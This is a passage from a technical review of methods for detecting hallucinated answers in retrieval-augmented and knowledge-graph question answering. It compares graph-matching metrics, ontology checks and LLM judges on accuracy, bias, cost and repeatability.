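Random flags would have been right 15.5% of the time. Flags from the published ontology were right 1.6 percentage points more often than that (95% interval −2.3 to 6.3), so they may have been no better than chance. The judge's flags were right 15.8 points more often than random ones. The data-derived ontology was nearly as precise as the judge but found only a fifth as many errors.

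The published ontology did better on 170 human-written questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered only 12% of them correctly. The ontology's flags on the model's answers beat random flags by 8.7 points, compared with 11.5 points for the judge's flags.

Most false alarms came from gaps in the ontology. Two annotators examined 32 of them from four graphs, and both attributed 17 to a term that the data used but the ontology didn't declare. On a private graph with many renamed terms, checks against the published ontology flagged between 56% and 73% of the correct answers, depending on the LLM.

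Even a complete ontology would miss many errors, because it describes which claims are possible, not which are true. In the Lovelace example, answers B, D and E fit an ontology as well as A does, since Paris is a place where a person can be born. C would fail only if the ontology declared that fathers are male. The experiments support this. The researchers planted errors that change a query's meaning but not its form, such as asking for a maximum instead of a minimum. The published and data-derived ontologies caught none of 245 such errors, while an LLM judge caught all 41 that it examined.

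The judge caught about 98% of the planted errors but only 40% of the agents' real errors. Planted errors are probably more obvious, and in the test on real answers, each LLM judged its own. Most of the good results for HalluGraph and S3KG also come from tests on artificial errors, so their performance might drop as much on real ones.

### How accurate judges are now

LLM-AggreFact, a collection of labelled claims and documents, is the most common test for both judges and small checkers. Its leaderboard averages balanced accuracy over eleven datasets (*GauntletScore*, 2026), but a model's score can vary widely between them. *HalluGuard* lists Qwen3-32B at 60.2% on ExpertQA, 85.9% on the RAG answers in RAGTruth and 90.0% on REVEAL.

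*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares a frontier LLM with a cheaper "decision model" that gives a verdict without writing text. On 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the LLM had a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and the decision model 73.3%. These figures can be compared with each other but not with leaderboard scores, because MiniCheck scored 61.6% in the same set-up, against a published 75.0% on another part of the benchmark. That gap is too large to be chance.

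LLM judges can be too strict or too lenient. With more reasoning effort, the frontier LLM accepted only 13% of the unsupported claims, but its balanced accuracy was 74%, so it probably rejected more than a third of the supported ones. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by contrast, a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini tended to miss hallucinations. Its balanced accuracy was 84% on FaithBench, where some of the human labels are wrong.

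### When judges agree with people

When errors are rare, an LLM judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still miss the errors. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, used a judge to label responses from five recent LLMs, including GPT-6 Astra. The judge agreed with the researchers in 102 of 105 cases on whether a response described its material faithfully. But it had labelled every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccuracies and had a balanced accuracy of 50%.

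Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed rate of agreement and c the rate expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the judge that labelled everything faithful, p and c are both 102/105, so κ is 0.

In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) used kappa to test two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about short texts that other models had written from small graphs. The researchers labelled texts by two of those models, T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra, from the same 110 graphs. T5-large is an older model trained for the task, and Nemotron-3-Ultra is a recent LLM.

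| Model that wrote the texts | Unfaithful texts | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 14 | Found 11, with 10 false alarms (κ = 0.56) | Found 11, with 3 false alarms (κ = 0.75) |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 9 | Found 1, with 5 false alarms (κ = 0.07) | Found 0, with 2 false alarms (κ = −0.03) |

DeepSeek agreed with the researchers on 97 of the 110 texts by each model, so the raw agreement rate does not show the difference.

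The main cause seems to be the kind of error rather than the number. Many of T5-large's errors were garbled names and wrong or reversed relations. DeepSeek caught all ten of these, and GLM caught eight. Nemotron's errors were all plausible additions that the graph didn't contain. Across both models, the judges flagged only one of twelve such additions. If Nemotron is typical of recent LLMs, LLM judges may be worst at catching the errors that are now most common.

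The evidence is limited. A single researcher labelled the texts, and a second settled the disputes after seeing the judges' explanations. Seeing them could have raised the agreement. The judges also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Other 2026 studies found that LLM judges agreed well with humans when examining single triples. *GRID* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted graphs from reports on cyberattacks and used GPT-5.4 mini to evaluate them. The model agreed with human reviewers on 325 of 378 verdicts (86.0%). Agreement was 80.6% on whether an extracted triple was right and 91.4% on whether the graph contained a known fact. *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to check triples that an LLM had added to graphs of long documents. On 100 triples, agreement between the judge and the researchers' own labels was κ = 0.765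 for whether the triple was correct and κ = 0.781 for whether the cited passage supported it.

The 86.0% is harder to interpret than the kappas because it doesn't correct for chance. Huang and colleagues had also refined the judge's prompts after inspecting trial outputs. Still, a kappa near 0.77 is far better than either judge's kappa on Nemotron's texts, possibly because a triple states a single claim explicitly, whereas a small addition inside a fluent sentence is easy to overlook. If so, extraction could make a judge more accurate, provided the extractor picks up the addition.

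### Biases in judges

LLM judges differ in strictness. DeepSeek and GLM ranked the text-writing models in much the same order, but DeepSeek found a faithfulness problem in 9.2% of GPT-5 mini's texts, while GLM found one in 3.4%. A developer who switches judges between two versions of a RAG system could therefore mistake the change of judge for an improvement in the system.

Position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, mainly affects judges that compare two answers. Ispas and colleagues describe checking individual facts as a way to avoid it. Ragas does this, so position bias is a weaker criticism of Ragas than of those judges.

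Sensitivity to the prompt remains a problem for LLM judges. In the KG-Guard experiments, Llama-4-Scout judged answers with and without the answering LLM's reasoning. Adding all of the reasoning raised the judge's F1 from 36.7 to 41.0 on WebQSP but lowered it from 68.8 to 60.8 on a Polish dataset.

Prompts also differ in which answers count as supported and which as hallucinated. Suppose the context gives Lovelace's birthplace as London and the answer gives it as England. The judge prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) allows only strict logical inference from the text and rules out outside knowledge. A judge following it literally would reject the answer, because the context doesn't mention that London is in England. The prompt in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) allows "reasonable inference", so a judge could accept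 the answer. Two competent judges may therefore disagree because their prompts define faithfulness differently.

An LLM judge may use outside knowledge even when told not to. In the RefChecker test, GPT-4 and Claude 2 were given this instruction, yet they often accepted triples after the researchers had hidden the evidence. An LLM extractor can also draw on outside knowledge. If it "corrects" Paris to London while extracting answer B, the graph won't contain the error and the metric will miss it.

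### Which errors each kind of metric detects

The table compares metrics that match two graphs, metrics that check each triple against the source text, and LLM judges that read the answer itself. "M" marks a result that someone has measured, at least on a small scale, and "R" marks one that follows from how the method works.

| Error or difficulty | Matching two graphs | Checking triples against text | LLM judge |
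|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity (B, E) | Exact matching usually catches it (M), but the path score can miss it (R) | Should catch it (R) | Usually catches it (M) |
| Reversed relation (C) | Entity counts miss it (R); S3KG narrowly caught one (M) | Should catch it (R) | Usually catches it (M) |
| Negation (D) | Depends on the extractor and the labels (R) | Depends on the extractor (R) | Should catch it (R) |
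| Wrong date or number | Exact matching catches it; embedding links often won't (R) | Should catch it (R) | Usually catches it (M) |
| Dropped condition | Misses it if the source graph also lacks the condition (R) | Can catch it (R) | Sometimes catches it (M) |
| Conclusion from several sentences | Often rejects a valid one (R) | Can fail if the text is in pieces (R) | Can accept it (R) |
| Paraphrase | Exact matching often rejects it (M) | Usually accepts it (R) | Usually accepts it (M) |
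| Omission | Needs a score that counts missing reference triples (R) | Misses it unless the check runs in reverse (R) | Finds most if asked about each fact (M) |
| Very short answer | Often fails (M) | Often has no triples to check (R) | Can use the question (R) |
| Plausible addition | Exact matching catches new names (R) | Depends on the extractor and checker (R) | Usually misses it (M) |

Matching two graphs works best when an error puts a new name in the answer. If the answer mentions Paris and the context doesn't, HalluGraph's entity count detects the mismatch without interpreting the text. An LLM judge usually catches this kind of error too, as the Semantic-KG tests showed, but exact matching has the advantage of checking every name in the graph, however long the answer is.

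The evidence for detecting reversed relations is stronger for LLM judges than for graph metrics. DeepSeek caught all the wrong and reversed relations in T5-large's texts. S3KG succeeded with the reversed tennis result, but that test was a single pair of sentences. An entailment model that checks C's triples should detect the reversal, but the GraphEval tests include no results for this kind of error.

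There are also no separate figures for negation. D contains the word "not", so a judge or an entailment model that reads the original sentence can easily notice the negation, but a graph metric can lose it during extraction or matching.

Priyanka and colleagues count wrong values as garbled entities in their labels, so the table reports a measured result for LLM judges on dates and numbers. Exact matching is equally suitable if both texts use the same format. It would reject "10 December 1815" where the context has "10/12/1815", unless the program first converts dates to a standard form.

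Access to the source text matters most when an answer drops a condition. Suppose an answer omits that the owner must register the phone for the warranty to cover water damage. If the extractor also leaves this condition out of the source graph, the two graphs match and the comparison misses the error. A model that compares the triple with the full source sentence still has access to the condition. DeepSeek and GLM flagged some texts that had lost a qualifier, though Priyanka and colleagues don't report how many the models missed.

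A graph metric can wrongly flag a correct conclusion as unsupported when the conclusion combines facts from several sentences. If the context contains the facts that Lord Byron was Lovelace's father and that Byron was born in London, an answer may correctly conclude that her father was born in London. The context graph contains both facts, but no triple joins "Lovelace's father" to London. The program would have to combine the two triples before looking for a match.

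Sometimes the source graph lacks a fact because its parts are in different passages. In an example Zhang and colleagues give from the novel *Voodoo Planet*, extraction from one passage at a time captured that two characters fought but not that they fought in a swamp, because the location was in another passage. An LLM judge with both passages in its prompt could connect the fight to the swamp.

Exact matching can fail on paraphrases because each text can yield different labels for the same thing. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) shows the entities that three programs extracted from one article about butterflies. GraphRAG produced separate nodes for "butterfly", "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies". Merging them all would fix many failed matches, but it could also attribute egg-laying to all butterflies instead of only females.

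LLM judges found most omissions when asked about specific facts. Priyanka and colleagues asked about each triple in the source graph separately. T5-large had left out at least one triple in 11 texts, and DeepSeek identified 10 of these texts and GLM identified 9. A developer can therefore give a judge a list of facts from the reference answer instead of a general instruction to look for gaps. The facts may be listed as graph triples or as sentences.

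A very short answer makes sense only alongside its question. Ragas gives the LLM both, so the LLM can expand "London" into "Ada Lovelace was born in London" before the check. A graph metric could also rewrite the answer as a full sentence before extracting triples. That would supply the missing relation, but the score would still depend on one or two triples.

### Cost and long contexts

Replacing the judge's verdict doesn't always reduce the number of LLM calls. These are the calls for one answer if the program stores nothing from earlier answers and needs no retries:

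| Design | LLM calls | What happens to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with a single rating | 1 | The LLM reads it once |
| Ragas faithfulness | 2 | The LLM reads it once |
| GraphEval | 1 | A small model reads it once per triple |
| RefChecker with an LLM checker | 2 or more | The LLM reads it at least once |
| Path or cluster score | 2 | The LLM reads it and writes out its triples |
| S3KG | 1 | The LLM reads it and writes out its triples |
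| KG-Guard | 0 | A graph network processes an existing graph |
| Ontology check | 0 | A database tests the query against the ontology |

GraphEval's LLM doesn't read the context, but its small model has to process the context again for every triple, so the total work is roughly the length of the context times the number of triples. Metrics that match two graphs take the most compute of those compared here, because their LLM has to write a long list of triples, while an LLM judge writes only a few verdicts.

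A longer context can also produce a less complete graph. Huang and colleagues' main extractor captured 78% to 81% of the known relations in three collections whose articles averaged 191 to 1,102 tokens. It captured 39% and 49% in two collections whose articles averaged about 6,600 and 11,000 tokens. Length may not be the only cause, since another extractor did better on the longest articles than on the shortest.

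Extraction can also make a metric much slower. Agrawal's run of GraphEval+ took eight hours, while checking sentences took 30 minutes. If both methods ran on all 1,600 summaries in the dataset, that is 18 seconds per summary for GraphEval+ and about one second for the sentence checks. Neither method uses an LLM judge, so the gap doesn't show that judges are faster. Ispas and colleagues ran judges on their own hardware, and each experiment took four to eight hours, even though their larger dataset had only 396 answers.

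Storing source graphs saves work when many answers depend on the same documents, but extracting triples from each passage separately misses relations that span several passages. Zhang and colleagues searched for these relations after building the graphs and added 5–9% more triples. They searched only the parts of each graph that a neural network had marked as incomplete, so the share of missed triples may be larger. The search takes extra LLM calls, but later questions can reuse the triples it adds.

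### Repeatability

Once the graphs exist, most graph scores are repeatable, except those that use a random procedure such as Louvain. Shen's entire method is repeatable because it uses fixed sentence-splitting software and a fixed embedding model. But it did little better than guessing, so a repeatable score isn't necessarily accurate.

If an LLM extracts the graphs, the variation comes from that step. In the worst case that Lamichhane and Yue found, a second extraction reproduced only about a third of the triples. A good checker's verdicts can be steadier. When Do Rosario and Atef ran the decision model twice on the same 495 claims, seven verdicts changed. These figures measure different things, and a changed triple doesn't always change the score, for example if only its wording differs. A fair comparison would repeat each full procedure and measure how much the final scores vary.

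Small variations can change a ranking. The two runs of the decision model differed by 0.8 points in balanced accuracy. A correction to the frontier LLM's run raised its score from 73.1% to 73.8% and moved it from just behind the decision model to just ahead.

TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues propose a consistency score that can reveal unstable extraction. Their confidence score needs only one run, but it requires token probabilities, which a commercial LLM may not provide.

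### What a flag tells a reviewer

For answer B, GraphEval would flag the triple (Ada Lovelace, born in, Paris), so a reviewer knows which claim to look up. Ragas gives similar information as a sentence, "Ada Lovelace was born in Paris", with a verdict and a short explanation. Triples are easier for a program to sort, for instance to collect all errors about birthplaces, but sentences are easier to read and less likely to leave out a condition stated in the answer.

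A reviewer can also use a triple to find the relevant passage if the source graph records where each fact came from. But a claim with no match in the graph may have no linked passage. The reviewer then has to search the text to find out whether the answer is wrong or the extractor missed the fact.

A judge's explanation is more informative, but it can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Orzechowski and colleagues measured what happens when an agent receives such an explanation and tries again. After reading the judge's explanations, the agents corrected 40 wrong answers but changed 83 correct answers to wrong ones. After flags from the published ontology, they corrected 28 and made 5 wrong. The ontology was no better than the judge at choosing which answers to flag, so the agents seem to have kept their correct answers more often when the ontology flagged them.

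When an ontology check flagged an answer, telling the agent which rule it had broken didn't clearly improve accuracy over just asking it to check the answer again. The specific message led to more corrections, but also to more correct answers being changed to wrong ones. The net difference in accuracy was 0.2 points per flagged answer, with an interval from −3.2 to 3.1.

KG-Guard gave better results in a similar loop. Its messages listed the entities it flagged as wrong, without giving reasons. After up to five rounds, the F1 of the final answers rose by 13 to 14.5 points. Most of the starting answers contained an error and KG-Guard was trained on similar answers, so its flags were far more likely to be right than those in the UniProt test. The accuracy of the flags probably mattered more than the amount of explanation.

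### Combining graph checks and judges

One way to combine the methods is to use an LLM judge only for triples that a simpler check can't verify. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* tests a design of this kind. A program first uses pattern matching to look for the parts of each extracted triple in the source text. If it can't find them, an LLM judge decides whether the text supports them in other words.

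Most of the parts that the pattern matching had rejected were correct but reworded. In a test on one company's report, only 1.6% of the subjects and 0.24% of the objects still counted as hallucinated after the judge's review. The researchers checked ten of the judge's decisions by hand and found all ten correct. That is a small sample, since even a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right.

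In the Lovelace example, this design would accept (Ada Lovelace, daughter of, Lord Byron), a true triple that exact matching rejects. The judge would also receive the reversed triple from C and could confirm the error. But it would not receive claims that the extractor missed, or triples that pass the first check, such as the one from D after an extractor has dropped the "not".

A second LLM call could reduce this risk by comparing the answer with the triples extracted from it and listing anything missing or distorted. The call wouldn't need the context, so its input would stay short however much text the retriever found. This step is worth testing because a graph metric computes its final score from the triples without checking that they match the answer.

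A similar cascade without triples, tested by do Rosario and Atef, passes a claim to the frontier LLM when the small decision model isn't confident. If the small model costs a fraction r of the LLM's price and passes on a share e of the claims, the cascade costs r + e times as much as using the LLM for everything. With r = 1/64 and e = 20%, that is about 22% as much.

The cascade changed the cost more than the accuracy, according to the summary in *GauntletScore*. The savings came from sending fewer claims to the LLM, not from how well the confidence score selected them. This is understandable, since the two models were about equally accurate. Passing a claim to the LLM improves the result only if the LLM is more likely than the small model to get that claim right.

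Combining checks doesn't always improve results. Orzechowski and colleagues combined the published and data-derived ontologies, flagging an answer if either one flagged it. This caught three more wrong answers than the published ontology alone, but it also flagged 28 more correct ones. In the study that tested the o3-mini judge, combining the verdicts of several LLMs did no better than using that judge alone.

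Combining two methods is most likely to help when they make different mistakes. The decision model and the frontier LLM had similar accuracy but made different mistakes, so a better way of choosing between their verdicts could improve accuracy. An exact entity check and an LLM judge may complement each other even more. Judges tend to miss plausible additions, while an entity check will flag any addition that introduces a new name. The entity check would also flag many harmless aliases, which a judge is well suited to clear. Neither would reliably catch an addition that uses only names from the source, such as an invented quarrel between Lovelace and Byron.
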